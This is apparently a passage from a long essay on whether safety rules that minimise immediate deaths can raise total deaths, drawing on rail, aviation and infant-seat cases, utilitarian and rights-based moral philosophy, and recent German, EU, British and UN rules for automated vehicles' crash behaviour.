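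A minister's answer in Parliament, recorded in Hansard as *Traffic congestion rail disruption* (2001), is evidence against a large move to the roads. The government's 160 automatic traffic counters around the country showed no significant overall increase in the weeks after the crash. That doesn't rule out five deaths. At Evans and Addison's rate of 3.6 deaths per billion passenger-kilometres, five deaths would take about 1.4 billion kilometres of extra car travel, roughly 1% of the traffic on British roads over two months, which the counters could easily have missed.

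Even if the restrictions caused the estimated five deaths, they saved lives overall if they prevented two derailments as deadly as Hatfield. Nobody knows whether they prevented that many. According to Hansard's *Rail passenger injuries*, the safety regulator was still asking Railtrack for estimates of the risk from cracked rails in November 2000, after the restrictions had begun.

Slowing the trains may also have replaced some risks on the railway with others. The minister said the restrictions could make stations more crowded. The Economist claimed that train drivers had to consult up to 16 pages of altered speed limits, which made them more likely to pass a red signal.

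### Driving after September 2001

After terrorists crashed four airliners in the United States on 11 September 2001, many Americans avoided flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer uses the term "dread risk" for a very unlikely event that kills many people at once. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), he analysed government data for the three months after the attacks and concluded that more Americans died on the road because they avoided flying than passengers had died on the four planes. A newspaper report quoted in Naughton's *Our skewed perceptions of risk* gives his figure as 353 extra road deaths, during a period when air travel fell by about 16%.

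Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon adjusted for time trends, weather and road conditions in *Driving fatalities after 9/11*. They estimated 344 extra driving deaths a month in late 2001 and about 2,170 in total, with the effect weakening over time. Another version of their study gives 327 a month and as many as 2,300 in total. Gigerenzer's estimate of 353 deaths covers a whole quarter, so either monthly figure is about three times his.

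The estimates vary so much partly because nobody recorded which drivers would otherwise have flown. A critique of Gigerenzer's article, subtitled *An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, raises the question of whether he wrongly drew conclusions about individuals from group figures. National totals can show that people flew less and that more people died on the roads, but not that the people who died were the ones who flew less. About 10,000 people die on American roads in a typical quarter, so the 353 extra deaths were a rise of only about 3.5%, and other causes can easily produce a change of that size.

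Regional data make the link more convincing. *9/11, Act II* (Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer, 2012) found that the rise in road deaths varied widely between regions, and that this variation was best explained by how much driving had increased in each. An unrelated national change, such as worse weather, would be unlikely to produce that pattern. The data still don't show how many of the extra miles replaced flights.

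People who avoid one kind of transport don't always choose a more dangerous one. After bombs killed train passengers in Madrid in March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains, but *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* found no matching rise in highway deaths. A planner who assumed Spaniards would react like Americans would have predicted too many highway deaths.

These studies mostly measure a response to fear, so airport security is a better example of a delay that authorities impose for safety. *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11* (Schneier, 2013) quotes an essay that reports one estimate of 500 or more extra road deaths a year, because the added delays and costs lead people to drive instead of taking short flights. The checks could still save lives overall. The September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, so preventing one attack on that scale every six years would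 offset 500 road deaths a year.

### Infant seats on aircraft

American airlines let a child under two travel on an adult's lap, usually for free. The NTSB wants every infant to have a suitable restraint, which would normally mean a separate seat and often a fare. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, agrees that an infant is safer in a proper seat but objects that some families would drive rather than pay for another ticket.

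In *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children*, Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003) asked how much switching from flying to driving would cancel the benefit of requiring child seats on planes. They didn't try to predict how many families would switch. Children under two boarded about 6.5 million flights a year. A child seat can help only in a crash that someone survives, and few airline deaths happen in such crashes, so Newman and colleagues estimated that a requirement would prevent just 0.4 deaths a year.

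They then assumed that a family of three would drive an extra 300 miles for each flight it avoided. The parents would be sober, about 30 years old and often on rural interstates, so their risk per mile would be 0.3 times the national average. With these figures, a million such drives cause about 2 deaths, while a million of the flights they replace cause about 0.8. Driving therefore adds roughly 1.15 deaths per million diverted flights, so diverting about 350,000 flights, or 5.4% of the total, would cancel the benefit. The break-even share changes considerably with the assumptions.

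| Assumption | Share of families switching that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 5.4% |
| 200 extra miles of driving per flight, instead of 300 | about 13% |
| Families' risk per mile is 0.2 times the average, instead of 0.3 | about 12% |
| Families' risk per mile equals the average | about 1% |

Newman and colleagues concluded that the threshold was probably between 5% and 10% of families. In 1995 the FAA had estimated that about 20% would drive, which would make the requirement cause more deaths than it prevented. Even if no families switched to driving, an extra $200 in fares per round trip would cost about $1.3 billion for each death prevented, around 90 times the value the US Department of Transportation now puts on a life.

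The FAA withdrew its plan for a requirement in August 2005. *Child Restraint Systems* (2005), the notice announcing the decision, reported that Newman and colleagues had found a likely net increase in deaths of children under two, but their model counted everyone in the family. If an infant bears a third of the family's risk, the threshold for infants alone is three times as high, about 16%. The requirement could therefore make babies safer and still increase total deaths, because more parents and older children would die on the road.

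A later FAA paper, *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011), estimated that a requirement would cause 72 extra deaths over ten years and save about one infant. It assumed that the average family's air travel would cost 45% more and that 14% of families would drive instead. For trips under 500 miles, the FAA assumed that a third would switch, partly because 95% of all travellers already use private vehicles at that distance. This is weak evidence, since families who fly such short distances presumably have a reason not to drive. The FAA admitted that travellers' willingness to switch between planes and cars "is not well established".

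But its conclusion hardly depends on the 14%. If road deaths are proportional to the number of families who switch to driving, only about 0.2% of families would need to switch to cause one death, which would cancel out the one infant saved. Flying had become much safer since the accidents that Newman and colleagues studied, so there were fewer deaths for the seats to prevent. The FAA counted three infants whom restraints could have saved between 1980 and 2011, and none after 1994.

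The NTSB's staff had challenged the whole argument in *Analysis of Diversion to Automobile* (2004). They looked at the drops in air travel during the 1981 air traffic controllers' strike, during the 1991 Gulf War and after the 2001 attacks. In each of those years, fewer people died in cars and light trucks than in the year before. Between 2000 and 2002 these deaths rose by slightly more than 1%, but deaths of children under five in all vehicles fell from 539 to 472.

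This shows that a drop in flying doesn't always bring a visible rise in road deaths, but the FAA's claim can't be tested with yearly totals. Seventy-two deaths over ten years is about seven a year, far too few to notice among tens of thousands of road deaths each year. Safer cars and better use of child seats could also have hidden an increase. The figures for young children also leave out the parents who would be driving.

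The NTSB's staff also compared the exemption for infants to letting passengers over 80 travel without a seat belt. This argument is about equal protection, so it doesn't depend on how many families would drive. But if parents respond to the requirement by driving, their infant makes a longer and usually more dangerous journey by road instead of flying on a lap.

AeroSafety World (2011) reported that the two sides mostly kept to their positions at an NTSB forum in December 2010, though they agreed that airlines should encourage voluntary use of the seats. There was still no requirement in September 2023, when the Association of Flight Attendants' *A Seat for Every Passenger* (2023) called for one. LegiScan's *US HB8972* (2024) records a bill in Congress the following year that would have let airlines make more use of restraints for children on an adult's lap. These restraints wouldn't require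 another ticket, but Newman and colleagues noted that the FAA didn't approve harnesses attached to the parent's belt for use during take-off or landing, because the adult could crush the child in a crash.

### When it is enough to count one network

The infant-seat case is the strongest of the three, because a very small amount of switching from flying to driving would cancel the benefit. For 2001, there is fairly good evidence that some people died because they drove, but the number is uncertain. For Hatfield, there is little evidence of either the extra driving or the derailments that slower trains prevented. None of these cases supports a general rule that safety delays cause deaths, but a life-count rule applied only to planes would require infant seats no matter how many families drove instead.

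It is still reasonable to count deaths on one network alone when few people will leave it. A rail safety measure that raises fares by 0.5% adds about one road death every seven years, so if it prevents one railway death a year, the road deaths won't change the decision. Some travellers also have no practical alternative. The FAA left routes to places such as Hawaii out of its calculation because families can't drive there, and Evans and Addison assumed that rail passengers without a car or a driving licence would stay on the train. These travellers might cancel their trips, which has drawbacks, including those that the value of travel time leaves out, but doesn't add to road deaths.

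Switching also does no harm if the alternative is equally safe. In Newman and colleagues' model, driving was safer than flying for trips under 135 miles, so diverting families from planes to cars on those trips would save lives. If a city slows its cars and some drivers take the train instead, counting only road deaths will probably understate the benefit.

A robotaxi company that makes its cars more cautious has to consider how impatient riders will travel instead, as well as whether the delay slows the uptake of automated cars. A rider who takes a train for the whole trip may be safer, but one who walks a kilometre instead of riding may not be. In Evans and Addison's figures, the risk of death per kilometre was about 15 times as high for pedestrians as for car occupants.

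## Does the argument tell against utilitarianism, or only against counting too little?

It is tempting to blame utilitarianism when a life-count rule costs more lives than it saves, because utilitarians have a reputation for wanting to save the greater number. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A life-count rule requires the option with the fewest immediate deaths.
2. In some situations, following a life-count rule leads to more deaths in total.
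3. Utilitarianism requires people to follow a life-count rule and to build it into their machines.
4. So in some situations, utilitarianism requires people to do what leads to more deaths in total.

The dispute is about premise 3. Act utilitarianism counts next year's deaths as well as today's, so it forbids what the life-count rule requires when the later deaths outweigh the immediate saving and the options are otherwise equal. Premise 3 is therefore false in exactly the situations that make premise 2 true. The argument fails against utilitarianism but succeeds against anyone who wants to minimise deaths and counts only the immediate ones.

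The argument relies on utilitarian reasoning, since the objection to the rule is that more people die. If new data showed that the rule saved lives in the long run, the same reasoning would support installing it. Someone who thinks a company has no right to let its cars steer into a bystander therefore needs a different argument.

A critic could fall back on the claim that people who try to apply utilitarianism will count only the deaths they can see, whatever the theory requires. That may well be true, but it is an objection to utilitarianism only if the theory is meant as a set of instructions.

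### A standard and a method

Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, separated an account of what makes acts right from a procedure for deciding what to do. He argued that critics who object that act utilitarianism is hard to apply have confused the two. Similarly, checkmate is the standard of success in chess, but a beginner who thinks only about checkmate will probably choose her tenth move badly.

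In *The Methods of Ethics*, a nineteenth-century defence of utilitarianism, Sidgwick considered people who pursue virtue so intensely that they become fanatics and neglect other conditions of happiness. He thought the effect on the general happiness should determine how far people cultivate virtue, but this standard doesn't require them to think about the general happiness constantly.

In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and Morality*, Railton (1984) distinguishes two forms of consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism and judges acts by their results. Subjective consequentialism is the view that people should try to work out which available act would do the most good, and then do it. Objective consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one that would in fact do the most good, however the person arrives at it. Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist"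 tries to meet the objective standard, using whatever way of thinking gets closest to it.

Calculating consequences is often not the best way to get good results. Some emergencies leave no time for it. A timid employee who deliberates about asking for a raise will talk himself out of it, and a tightrope walker who reflects on the value of concentration may fall. Railton recommends developing a habit of helping at once in emergencies. A prompt response will sometimes be worse than a considered one, but nobody can acquire a habit of acting quickly only when quickness is best.

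Cars have a similar limit. Suppose a planner always brakes in its own lane, because one that sometimes swerved would also swerve at false alarms. One day the car brakes and kills five people when swerving would have killed one. On Railton's view, braking was the wrong act, but the designers may still have been right to build the car that way. He similarly judges a man called Juan, who pays for an extra trip to see his unhappy wife when the money could have helped dig a well in a drought-stricken village. The trip is the wrong act, but if Juan were less devoted to his wife, he might become cynical and do less good over his lifetime.

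Railton imagines a demon that punishes humanity whenever people fail to follow Kant's ethics. Consequentialists would then have reason to become Kantians, he says, and perhaps to erase their own theory from memory. Their theory could still be true, because whether a theory is true and whether people should believe it are separate questions. This distinction answers the charge that utilitarians must install a life-count rule, but it gives an engineer little guidance about what to install instead. Railton accepts that choosing a method is a difficult empirical question.

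### Two levels and public rules

The British philosopher R. M. Hare offered a more definite plan in *Moral Thinking* (1981). In everyday life, people should follow simple, well-learned principles without calculating. When they have time and good information, they should use utilitarian reasoning to choose those principles and to settle conflicts between them. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, classes Hare, like Railton, as an indirect utilitarian, someone who separates the decision procedure from the criterion of rightness.

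Hare's plan suits a car company better than it suits a person. A person in an emergency may be tempted to start calculating and make an exception for herself. A company's engineers can spend months comparing rules, and the car's planner then applies the chosen one in a fraction of a second. But the car can't do that slower, more careful thinking itself when it meets a case the engineers never imagined.

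Rule utilitarians go further than Hare, because they think an act is right if it follows the best rules. John Harsanyi, an economist who worked on game theory, compared how act and rule utilitarians choose. An act utilitarian takes everyone else's behaviour as given and picks her own best act, whereas a rule utilitarian picks one policy for everybody and so takes account of how people behave when they can rely on it. A company that writes software for a whole fleet is in much the same position as the rule utilitarian.

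Brad Hooker, in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), judges a code of rules by the expected consequences if the overwhelming majority of each new generation accepted it, including the burden of teaching it. Railton doubts that any theory of this kind can work, because rules that would be best if everyone accepted them can be disastrous when most people don't. If every car were automated, for example, the best rule might let cars cross a junction half a second apart, but a car that followed that rule among human drivers would cause crashes. Hooker's code includes a rule to prevent disasters, which would stop the car from following the junction rule in those conditions.

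A company can avoid most of this difficulty by asking what its own fleet's rule will do on today's roads. This is close to act utilitarianism, where the act is installing the software. Act and rule utilitarians can therefore both reject the life-count rule because a different rule would have better results.

### The surgeon nobody catches

Thomson's surgeon, who could kill one healthy patient to save five, is harder for a utilitarian to explain. In the earlier version, news of the operation frightened five people away from clinics, and the later deaths outweighed the lives saved. If nobody ever finds out, those later deaths don't happen, the operation saves four lives on balance, and an act utilitarian seems to have to approve of it. The utilitarian can't avoid this conclusion by counting more consequences, because the example leaves none out.

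One reply is that a real surgeon could never be sure the killing would stay secret. If discovery would lead 2,000 people to die because they avoided hospitals, a 1-in-500 chance of discovery is enough to cancel the four lives gained. That is a good reason for every actual surgeon to refuse. But it makes the killing wrong because of the risk of discovery, which implies that the killing would be less wrong if the surgeon hid the body more carefully.

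Sidgwick accepted part of this conclusion. In a passage reproduced in Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine* (2006), he says a utilitarian should sometimes hold that secrecy can make a bad act good, contrary to the common view, but that this opinion "should itself be kept comparatively secret". Bernard Williams called the idea "Government House utilitarianism", comparing its supporters to colonial officials who govern by principles they don't disclose to the people they rule.

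Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). They argue that accepting such secrecy explains how people can reasonably hold a consequentialist theory while disapproving of some of its implications. Railton also rejects the demand that a true moral theory always be safe to announce. He points out that this demand exempts the act of publishing a theory from being judged by its results. Their position is consistent, but it would in principle allow a car company to hide its crash rule from the people the rule might kill.

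A rule utilitarian can forbid the secret operation. If surgeons generally accepted a rule that let them kill patients whenever nobody would find out, patients would soon learn of the rule, even if they never learned of a particular killing. They would stay away from hospitals, so the rule would have terrible results.

This gives the verdict most people want, but perhaps not for the right reason. In the story, no other surgeon is acting on the rule and no patient is frightened. Hardly anyone who is certain the surgeon acts wrongly has worked out what would happen if the whole profession accepted a different rule, so their certainty must come from somewhere else.

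A utilitarian can say that our reaction against the surgeon's killing comes from upbringing. People learn to condemn killing in a world where killers often get caught and usually misjudge the benefits, and they can't suppress that reaction when a story removes those facts. This weakens the surgeon case as evidence, but someone could dismiss almost any moral intuition in the same way, including the intuition that it is better to save five people than one.

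### Rights and consent

Many philosophers who reject utilitarianism think the objection to the surgeon has nothing to do with later deaths. The most radical of them, John Taurek, denied that numbers matter in themselves. *Taurek, numbers and probabilities* (Lawlor 2006) describes Taurek's main example, a version of Anscombe's drug case in which the same dose can save either one patient or five. Taurek suggested tossing a coin, which gives everyone an equal chance.

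Taurek (1977), in *Should the numbers count?*, based this on the claim that "suffering is not additive in this way". If many people each have a minor headache, nobody has a migraine. Similarly, none of the five would lose more than one life. Muñoz (2022), in *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value*, finds the position baffling because Taurek agrees that more trinkets are better than fewer, as are more pleasures for one person, but denies that two happy lives are better than one.

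One of Taurek's arguments concerns a choice between saving one stranger's life and saving another stranger's arm. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, summarises the argument. The second stranger may save his own arm if the choice is his, and what we ought to do must be the same as what he ought to do, so it can't be true that we ought to save the life. The weak step is the claim that our duty must match his. He may have a permission that we lack, because he would lose his own arm by saving the life and we would lose nothing.

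Taurek's view is also much weaker when people choose a rule in advance. Suppose six people know that an emergency will put five of them in one group and one in another, but not who will be where. A rule of saving the larger group gives each of them a five-in-six chance of surviving, while a coin toss gives each a one-in-two chance. All six therefore have a personal reason to prefer saving the larger group, and that reason doesn't depend on adding up different people's losses. But real road users can partly predict which group they will be in. Someone who always cycles alone has less reason to agree to the rule than someone who travels by bus.

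Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, gives numbers more weight but limits what anyone may do to save more people. She treats the surgeon's patient as having a right that works as a side constraint, which means that people may pursue the greater good only in ways that respect the right, rather than weighing it against the five lives. The difficulty is explaining why turning the tram doesn't violate the same right, and she compares many cases in which one person dies and five survive.

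| How someone saves the five | How the one person dies | Kamm's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Turns the tram | The tram hits him | Permissible |
| Swings the five clear on a huge turntable | Their weight sets off a rockfall | Permissible |
| Stops the tram with a bomb | A piece of the bomb hits him | Impermissible |
| Pushes the tram aside with a second tram | The second tram hits him on its way | Impermissible |
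| Drops him off a bridge in front of the tram | His body stops the tram | Impermissible |

The immediate count is the same in every row, and we can suppose the later deaths are too. If these verdicts are right, neither number explains them. Kamm thinks the acts in the last three rows are wrong even for the driver, who would otherwise kill the five himself. Foot's reason why the driver may turn the tram, which Thomson accepted in 2008, would also permit him to drop the man off the bridge.

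Kamm's own explanation is that harm is permissible if it results from the good itself, or from something that amounts to the good, but not if it results directly from a mere means of producing the good. When the tram moves away, the five are out of danger, and nothing further has to happen. A bomb only causes the tram to move away, so on this principle it is wrong to set one off if a fragment of the bomb would kill a bystander. Kamm calls the principle rough and expects to revise it as new cases arise. A planner could follow a simpler version, such as never using one person's body to stop a danger to others. In Keeling's example of a skidding motorcyclist, that rule would make the car brake instead of ramming him.

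Kamm also rejects Thomson's later appeal to the workman's consent, because she thinks people may sometimes impose burdens on others without it. For example, a government may conscript soldiers, and a witness may give evidence that sends someone to prison. In a case closer to the tram one, she thinks a bystander may put a shield around the five even if he knows the tram will bounce off it and kill someone else. But the victim doesn't have to cooperate, and may send the tram back if he can.

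Consent could still matter to a car company. A passenger who knows that a car might sacrifice her, and gets in anyway, has accepted a risk that a pedestrian never agreed to. Her consent would support endangering passengers before bystanders, but only if the company had told passengers about the risk.

None of these views is that utilitarians count too few deaths. If Kamm is right, a utilitarian could predict every later death correctly and still be wrong about the surgeon. Following her constraint might also lead to more deaths, even in the long run, and someone who accepts the constraint has to accept those deaths.

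### Consequences nobody can foresee

Utilitarians escaped premise 3 by counting all consequences, but nobody can foresee them all. James Lenman made this an objection to consequentialism in 2000. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) sets out the argument, many important actions affect which people will exist, and many trivial ones help to cause such actions. Their effects therefore spread too far to trace, and the consequences we can foresee are a tiny part of the total.

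The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves agrees with much of this. In *Cluelessness*, she imagines helping an old lady across the road. The help slightly changes when both of them reach each later point on their way home, so they delay or hurry other people. If one of those people conceives a child that day, it will almost certainly be a different child, with a different life and different descendants. A car that brakes instead of swerving has the same kind of effect.

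Greaves rejects the hope, held by some philosophers, that such effects fade over time or cancel out. The number of affected people grows with each generation, and a sum of random gains and losses tends to move further from zero as more are added. Suppose a choice saves four lives immediately and also has 10,000 unforeseen effects, each equally likely to save a life or end one. On average, the unforeseen effects add up to a net gain or loss of about 80 lives, far more than the four saved immediately. The chance that the choice has the better outcome is only about 52%.

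Greaves answers that people should compare expected results. Helping the old lady and not helping her are equally likely to lead to a murderous dictator, so those possibilities cancel out in the expected value and leave only the foreseeable effects. The four lives are therefore still a good reason to act.

Lenman objects that this assumes a principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when no evidence favours any of them. The principle can lead to contradictions. If all you know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" gives red a probability of one half, while dividing them into ten colours gives it one tenth. Greaves replies that only the unrestricted principle fails, and that medical statistics would be impossible without some version of it. She seems right about the old lady, where each story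 has an exact mirror image.

In many real choices, the possible good and bad side effects are not symmetrical. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bed nets to protect children from malaria. Saving a child's life also affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad, with no agreed way to weigh them. She calls this complex cluelessness. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make the problem worse than she believes.

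The adoption effect is a complex case too. A life-count rule might put buyers off, or it might reassure the pedestrians and city councils whose permission the cars need. Suppose the rule saves four lives immediately, and reasonable forecasts of the extra deaths later range from two to ten. Greaves considers several tests for such disagreements. Under the most liberal test, an option is permissible unless every forecast favours the same alternative, so the company may install the rule or leave it out. Under the strictest test, an option is permissible only if no forecast favours an alternative, so neither choice is permissible.

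A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, replies to Lenman by separating what matters from whether anyone can track it, as Bales does. Lenman thinks an adequate theory has to guide people. Both can be partly right, because unforeseeable deaths still matter even though a designer can't use them to choose between two rules.

### A forecast that barely beats a coin toss

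Forecasts can be nearly useless even when the later deaths are not wholly unforeseeable. Suppose option A saves four more lives than option B immediately. A forecast estimates that A will cause six extra deaths later, with a standard deviation of 20, which measures how far from six the true figure is likely to be. The immediate count favours A, while the wider calculation favours B by two lives. If the errors follow a bell curve, the probability that the later deaths really exceed four is:

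**P(Z > (4 − 6) ÷ 20) = P(Z > −0.1) ≈ 54%**

Here *Z* is the error measured in standard deviations. Someone who switches from A to B because of the forecast will pick the option with fewer deaths only 54% of the time. If the standard deviation were 2 instead of 20, that would rise to 84%.

Choosing B can still be worthwhile with a 54% chance of saving lives overall, because it saves an expected two lives. Over 100 decisions like this with unrelated errors, the expected saving is 200 lives with a standard deviation of 200, so the chance of saving lives overall is 84%. A fleet may not get this benefit, because if every car relies on the same forecasting model and the model is wrong in the same way each time, the chance after 100 decisions is still 54%.

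The 54% also takes the forecast at face value. Suppose experience with similar choices suggests that later effects average out to zero, with a standard deviation of 10 lives. The standard way to combine that experience with the forecast is to give the forecast a weight of:

**10² ÷ (10² + 20²) = 0.2**

The best estimate of the later deaths is then 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, well below four, so the planner should choose A. The planner should switch to B only if the forecast is above 20 later deaths. A sensible utilitarian who tries to count everything will therefore often make the same choice as someone who counts only the immediate deaths.

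### Three designs

A company that wants to save lives could have its cars count immediate deaths, forecast all the effects of each choice, or follow a public rule that the company has chosen for its overall effects.

| Design | Works best when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Count immediate deaths | The choice is a one-off and nobody can say which option is worse later | The same choice recurs, or people change their behaviour because of it |
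| Forecast all effects of each choice | There is time to decide and good evidence about later effects | The forecast is poor, or the forecaster wants a particular answer |
| Follow a public rule | The situation is common enough to measure the results | An unusual case arises, or people exploit the rule |

Forecasting everything is dangerous, though it sounds the most utilitarian, because a long enough forecast can excuse almost any present harm. A one-in-a-million chance of saving ten million lives has an expected value of ten lives, which on paper would justify killing nine people today. But nobody can reliably tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-ten-million chance, which would have an expected value of only one life.

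A company could make this mistake with ordinary figures. In the earlier example, self-driving cars prevented 20,000 deaths a year, or about 55 a day. An executive could use that forecast to defend hiding a fault that will kill 20 people, if admitting it would delay the cars by a day. The calculation leaves out what happens if the public finds out, but the executive could defend that omission by predicting that the fault will stay hidden.

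A public rule makes this kind of excuse harder, because the company has to commit before it knows whom the rule will hurt, and outsiders can check whether it follows the rule. The company still needs forecasts to choose the rule, but it can improve them as the fleet drives. For a common situation such as passing a cyclist, it could compare injuries under two passing distances over millions of miles. It can't do this for five-against-one emergencies if there are only about 11 a year in the United States. A rule for those emergencies has to rely on indirect evidence, such as how often the cars detect people who aren't there.

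Committing to a rule also means following it when it gives a bad result. A car that always brakes in its lane will occasionally kill five people when it could have killed one. If the company allows exceptions whenever the planner predicts a better outcome, it returns to forecasting each choice, with the same false alarms. It could safely allow exceptions only for situations the car can recognise almost without error. A rule with the best overall results may also put most of the risk on one group, and anyone who agrees with Kamm will want limits on what a rule can do to a person, however good its overall results.

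The simple count is the best available method when someone has to act at once and has no evidence that either option will have worse effects later. A helicopter crew in a flood that can reach either a roof with five people or a roof with one should normally go to the five. The crew has no reason to think that this choice will lead to more deaths later, and all six people could die while it investigated.

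## What do laws and official codes say about counting lives?

Governments have already limited what a car company may put in its public rule. Most official texts prohibit a car from choosing between people by age or sex. They give much less guidance on whether it may choose based on how many people are at risk.

### The German Ethics Commission

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed 14 experts to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. They included engineers, lawyers, car executives and a Catholic bishop, and Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional court judge, chaired them. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules. Rule 9, on crashes that a car can't avoid, has four parts:

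- The car must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- Nobody may offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- People involved in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who aren't.

The ban on offsetting seems to conflict with the permission to reduce injuries. The ban follows a 2006 judgment of Germany's constitutional court on a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because that treats them as mere instruments. A member of the commission explained in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* that software is different because the plane contains real, identifiable people, while a programmer reduces casualties without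 knowing who the victims will be.

The commission compared programming that minimises the number of victims with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but, before anyone knows who they will be, lowers the risk for everyone, including them. On this argument, a car may be programmed this way only if the programming reduces every road user's risk equally.

That condition is hard to meet. If cars face 11 five-against-one choices a year, as guessed earlier, and would always hit the five without a life-count rule, the rule cuts deaths from 55 to 11. If everybody is equally likely to be in any of the six positions, each person's risk falls by four-fifths. But if some people always travel alone and others always travel in groups of five, deaths among the groups fall from 55 to none, while deaths among the lone travellers rise from none to 11. The rule still saves 44 lives, but it fails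 the commission's test because it raises the lone travellers' risk.

The commission also refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several in an actual emergency. The two positions seem to conflict, since a car in an emergency only does what it was programmed to do. One way to reconcile them is to let the car count people who are already in danger, but never steer into somebody who was safe. Where several lives are already under threat, the commission thought it reasonable to choose the course that kills the fewest people. However, its members couldn't fully agree, and they recommended further study.

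They were more willing to count lives when deciding whether to allow the cars. Under rule 2, the state may license automated driving only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving.

The commission also knew that a simple rule can cause harm indirectly. Rule 7 requires a car to damage property rather than injure a person, but that damage could itself hurt people, for example if it makes a tanker leak oil or cuts off a city's electricity. The commission kept the rule because it should reduce harm in most cases and engineers can't yet build a car that predicts all these effects.

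### The 2021 German law

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved operating areas. The act requires these vehicles to have a system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority. If every option endangers someone's life, the system may not weigh people differently based on personal characteristics.

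Lawmakers therefore adopted the priority for life and the ban on choosing by personal features, but left out the ban on offsetting victims and the protection of people not involved in creating the risk. The number of people in a group isn't a personal characteristic, so the act neither forbids counting lives nor requires it. A manufacturer whose car steered into a bystander to save five people could point to the duty to reduce harm, but would still have to answer the constitutional argument. German criminal law is another obstacle, because the commission notes that a driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully, although a court may find him not culpable in the circumstances. A programmer who makes the same choice months in advance has a much weaker excuse.

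### Fair shares of risk in Europe

In 2020 an expert group convened by the European Commission published *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*. Its chair, Jean-François Bonnefon, was one of the researchers behind the surveys on sacrificing passengers. The group suggested that a car's behaviour in an unavoidable crash can be ethical if it results from how the car distributes risk all the time, with the aim of making roads safer and more equal for different kinds of road user. The group didn't propose a rule for choosing victims in such a crash.

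The number of people at risk still matters on this approach, because more people means more expected harm, but the total doesn't decide the matter alone. When the car between the lorry and the cyclist moves towards the cyclist, total deaths fall but cyclists' deaths rise. The group's concern for equality counts against that move, but the group doesn't specify how much weight equality should get, so planners such as Geisslinger's have to include their own weights.

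The report was only advice. The binding rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which the European Commission amended in March 2026. The original text repeats the German ban on weighting by personal characteristics almost word for word and adds that the car may not rank people outside it below those inside. A planner can comply by weighting everyone equally or by favouring pedestrians. The text doesn't mention the number of people at risk.

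It also requires the car to consider road users' vulnerability, which is hard to separate from their personal characteristics. In Geisslinger's harm formula, a collision that changes a 40 kg child's speed by 49 km/h would change an 80 kg adult's by 48 km/h, so the child gets a slightly higher harm score even though nobody has entered an age. The requirement most likely means that the car should treat a cyclist as more vulnerable than someone in another car, without comparing one cyclist with another.

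### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and making British roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. In June 2026, the government published ten draft principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026), a public consultation that closed on 9 September. BIBA (2026), the trade body for British insurance brokers, reports that the final version should go before Parliament in 2027.

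None of the principles deals with a choice between five people and one. The closest is Principle 6, under which a vehicle should seek to minimise risk to its occupants and everybody else, avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to one group, and minimise the potential for harm when a safety risk occurs. This supports basing decisions on expected harm, within limits of fairness.

The aim of making roads safer involves comparing total harm with and without self-driving cars, so it could include several downstream effects that a crash rule misses. For example, if the cars made human drivers more reckless, the extra crashes would count. But road safety wouldn't normally include a patient who dies at home because a stopped car delayed the ambulance.

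The government rejected a numerical target, partly because trials would produce too little data. A rough calculation supports this. About five people die per billion vehicle miles on British roads. To show with 95% confidence that its cars kill no more often than that, a company would need them to drive about 600 million miles without a death. A trial fleet of 100 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take 120 years to cover that distance. The government therefore plans to assess behaviour, such as how well a car anticipates hazards, much as an examiner does in a driving test.

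The government also considered requiring the cars to be safer than careful and competent drivers. A survey by DG Cities suggested that this could significantly increase public support, but the government decided that a higher standard would delay the cars and any lives saved they might bring. Both arguments are about the adoption effect, and the consultation doesn't estimate whether weaker public support or a higher standard would cause the longer delay.

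### United Nations and US federal rules

In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. The rules require manufacturers to show that a system performs at least as well as a competent human driver, keep an audited safety management system, and monitor and report how the vehicles perform in use (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

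Countries approve cars in different ways, so there are two texts. One is a draft regulation for countries that have joined a 1958 agreement on approving vehicles. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), it counts as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of those countries object. The other is a global technical regulation, and each country can decide whether to write it into its own law.

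Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an article from an American law firm, quotes the January draft of the global technical regulation. Under the draft, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and if the system can't avoid one, it must aim to reduce the severity. Suppose five people run in front of a car that could swerve into one person on the pavement. Swerving might reduce the severity, but it would also cause a collision with someone who was in no danger. The draft's wording therefore seems to favour braking over swerving, though it never mentions numbers of lives.

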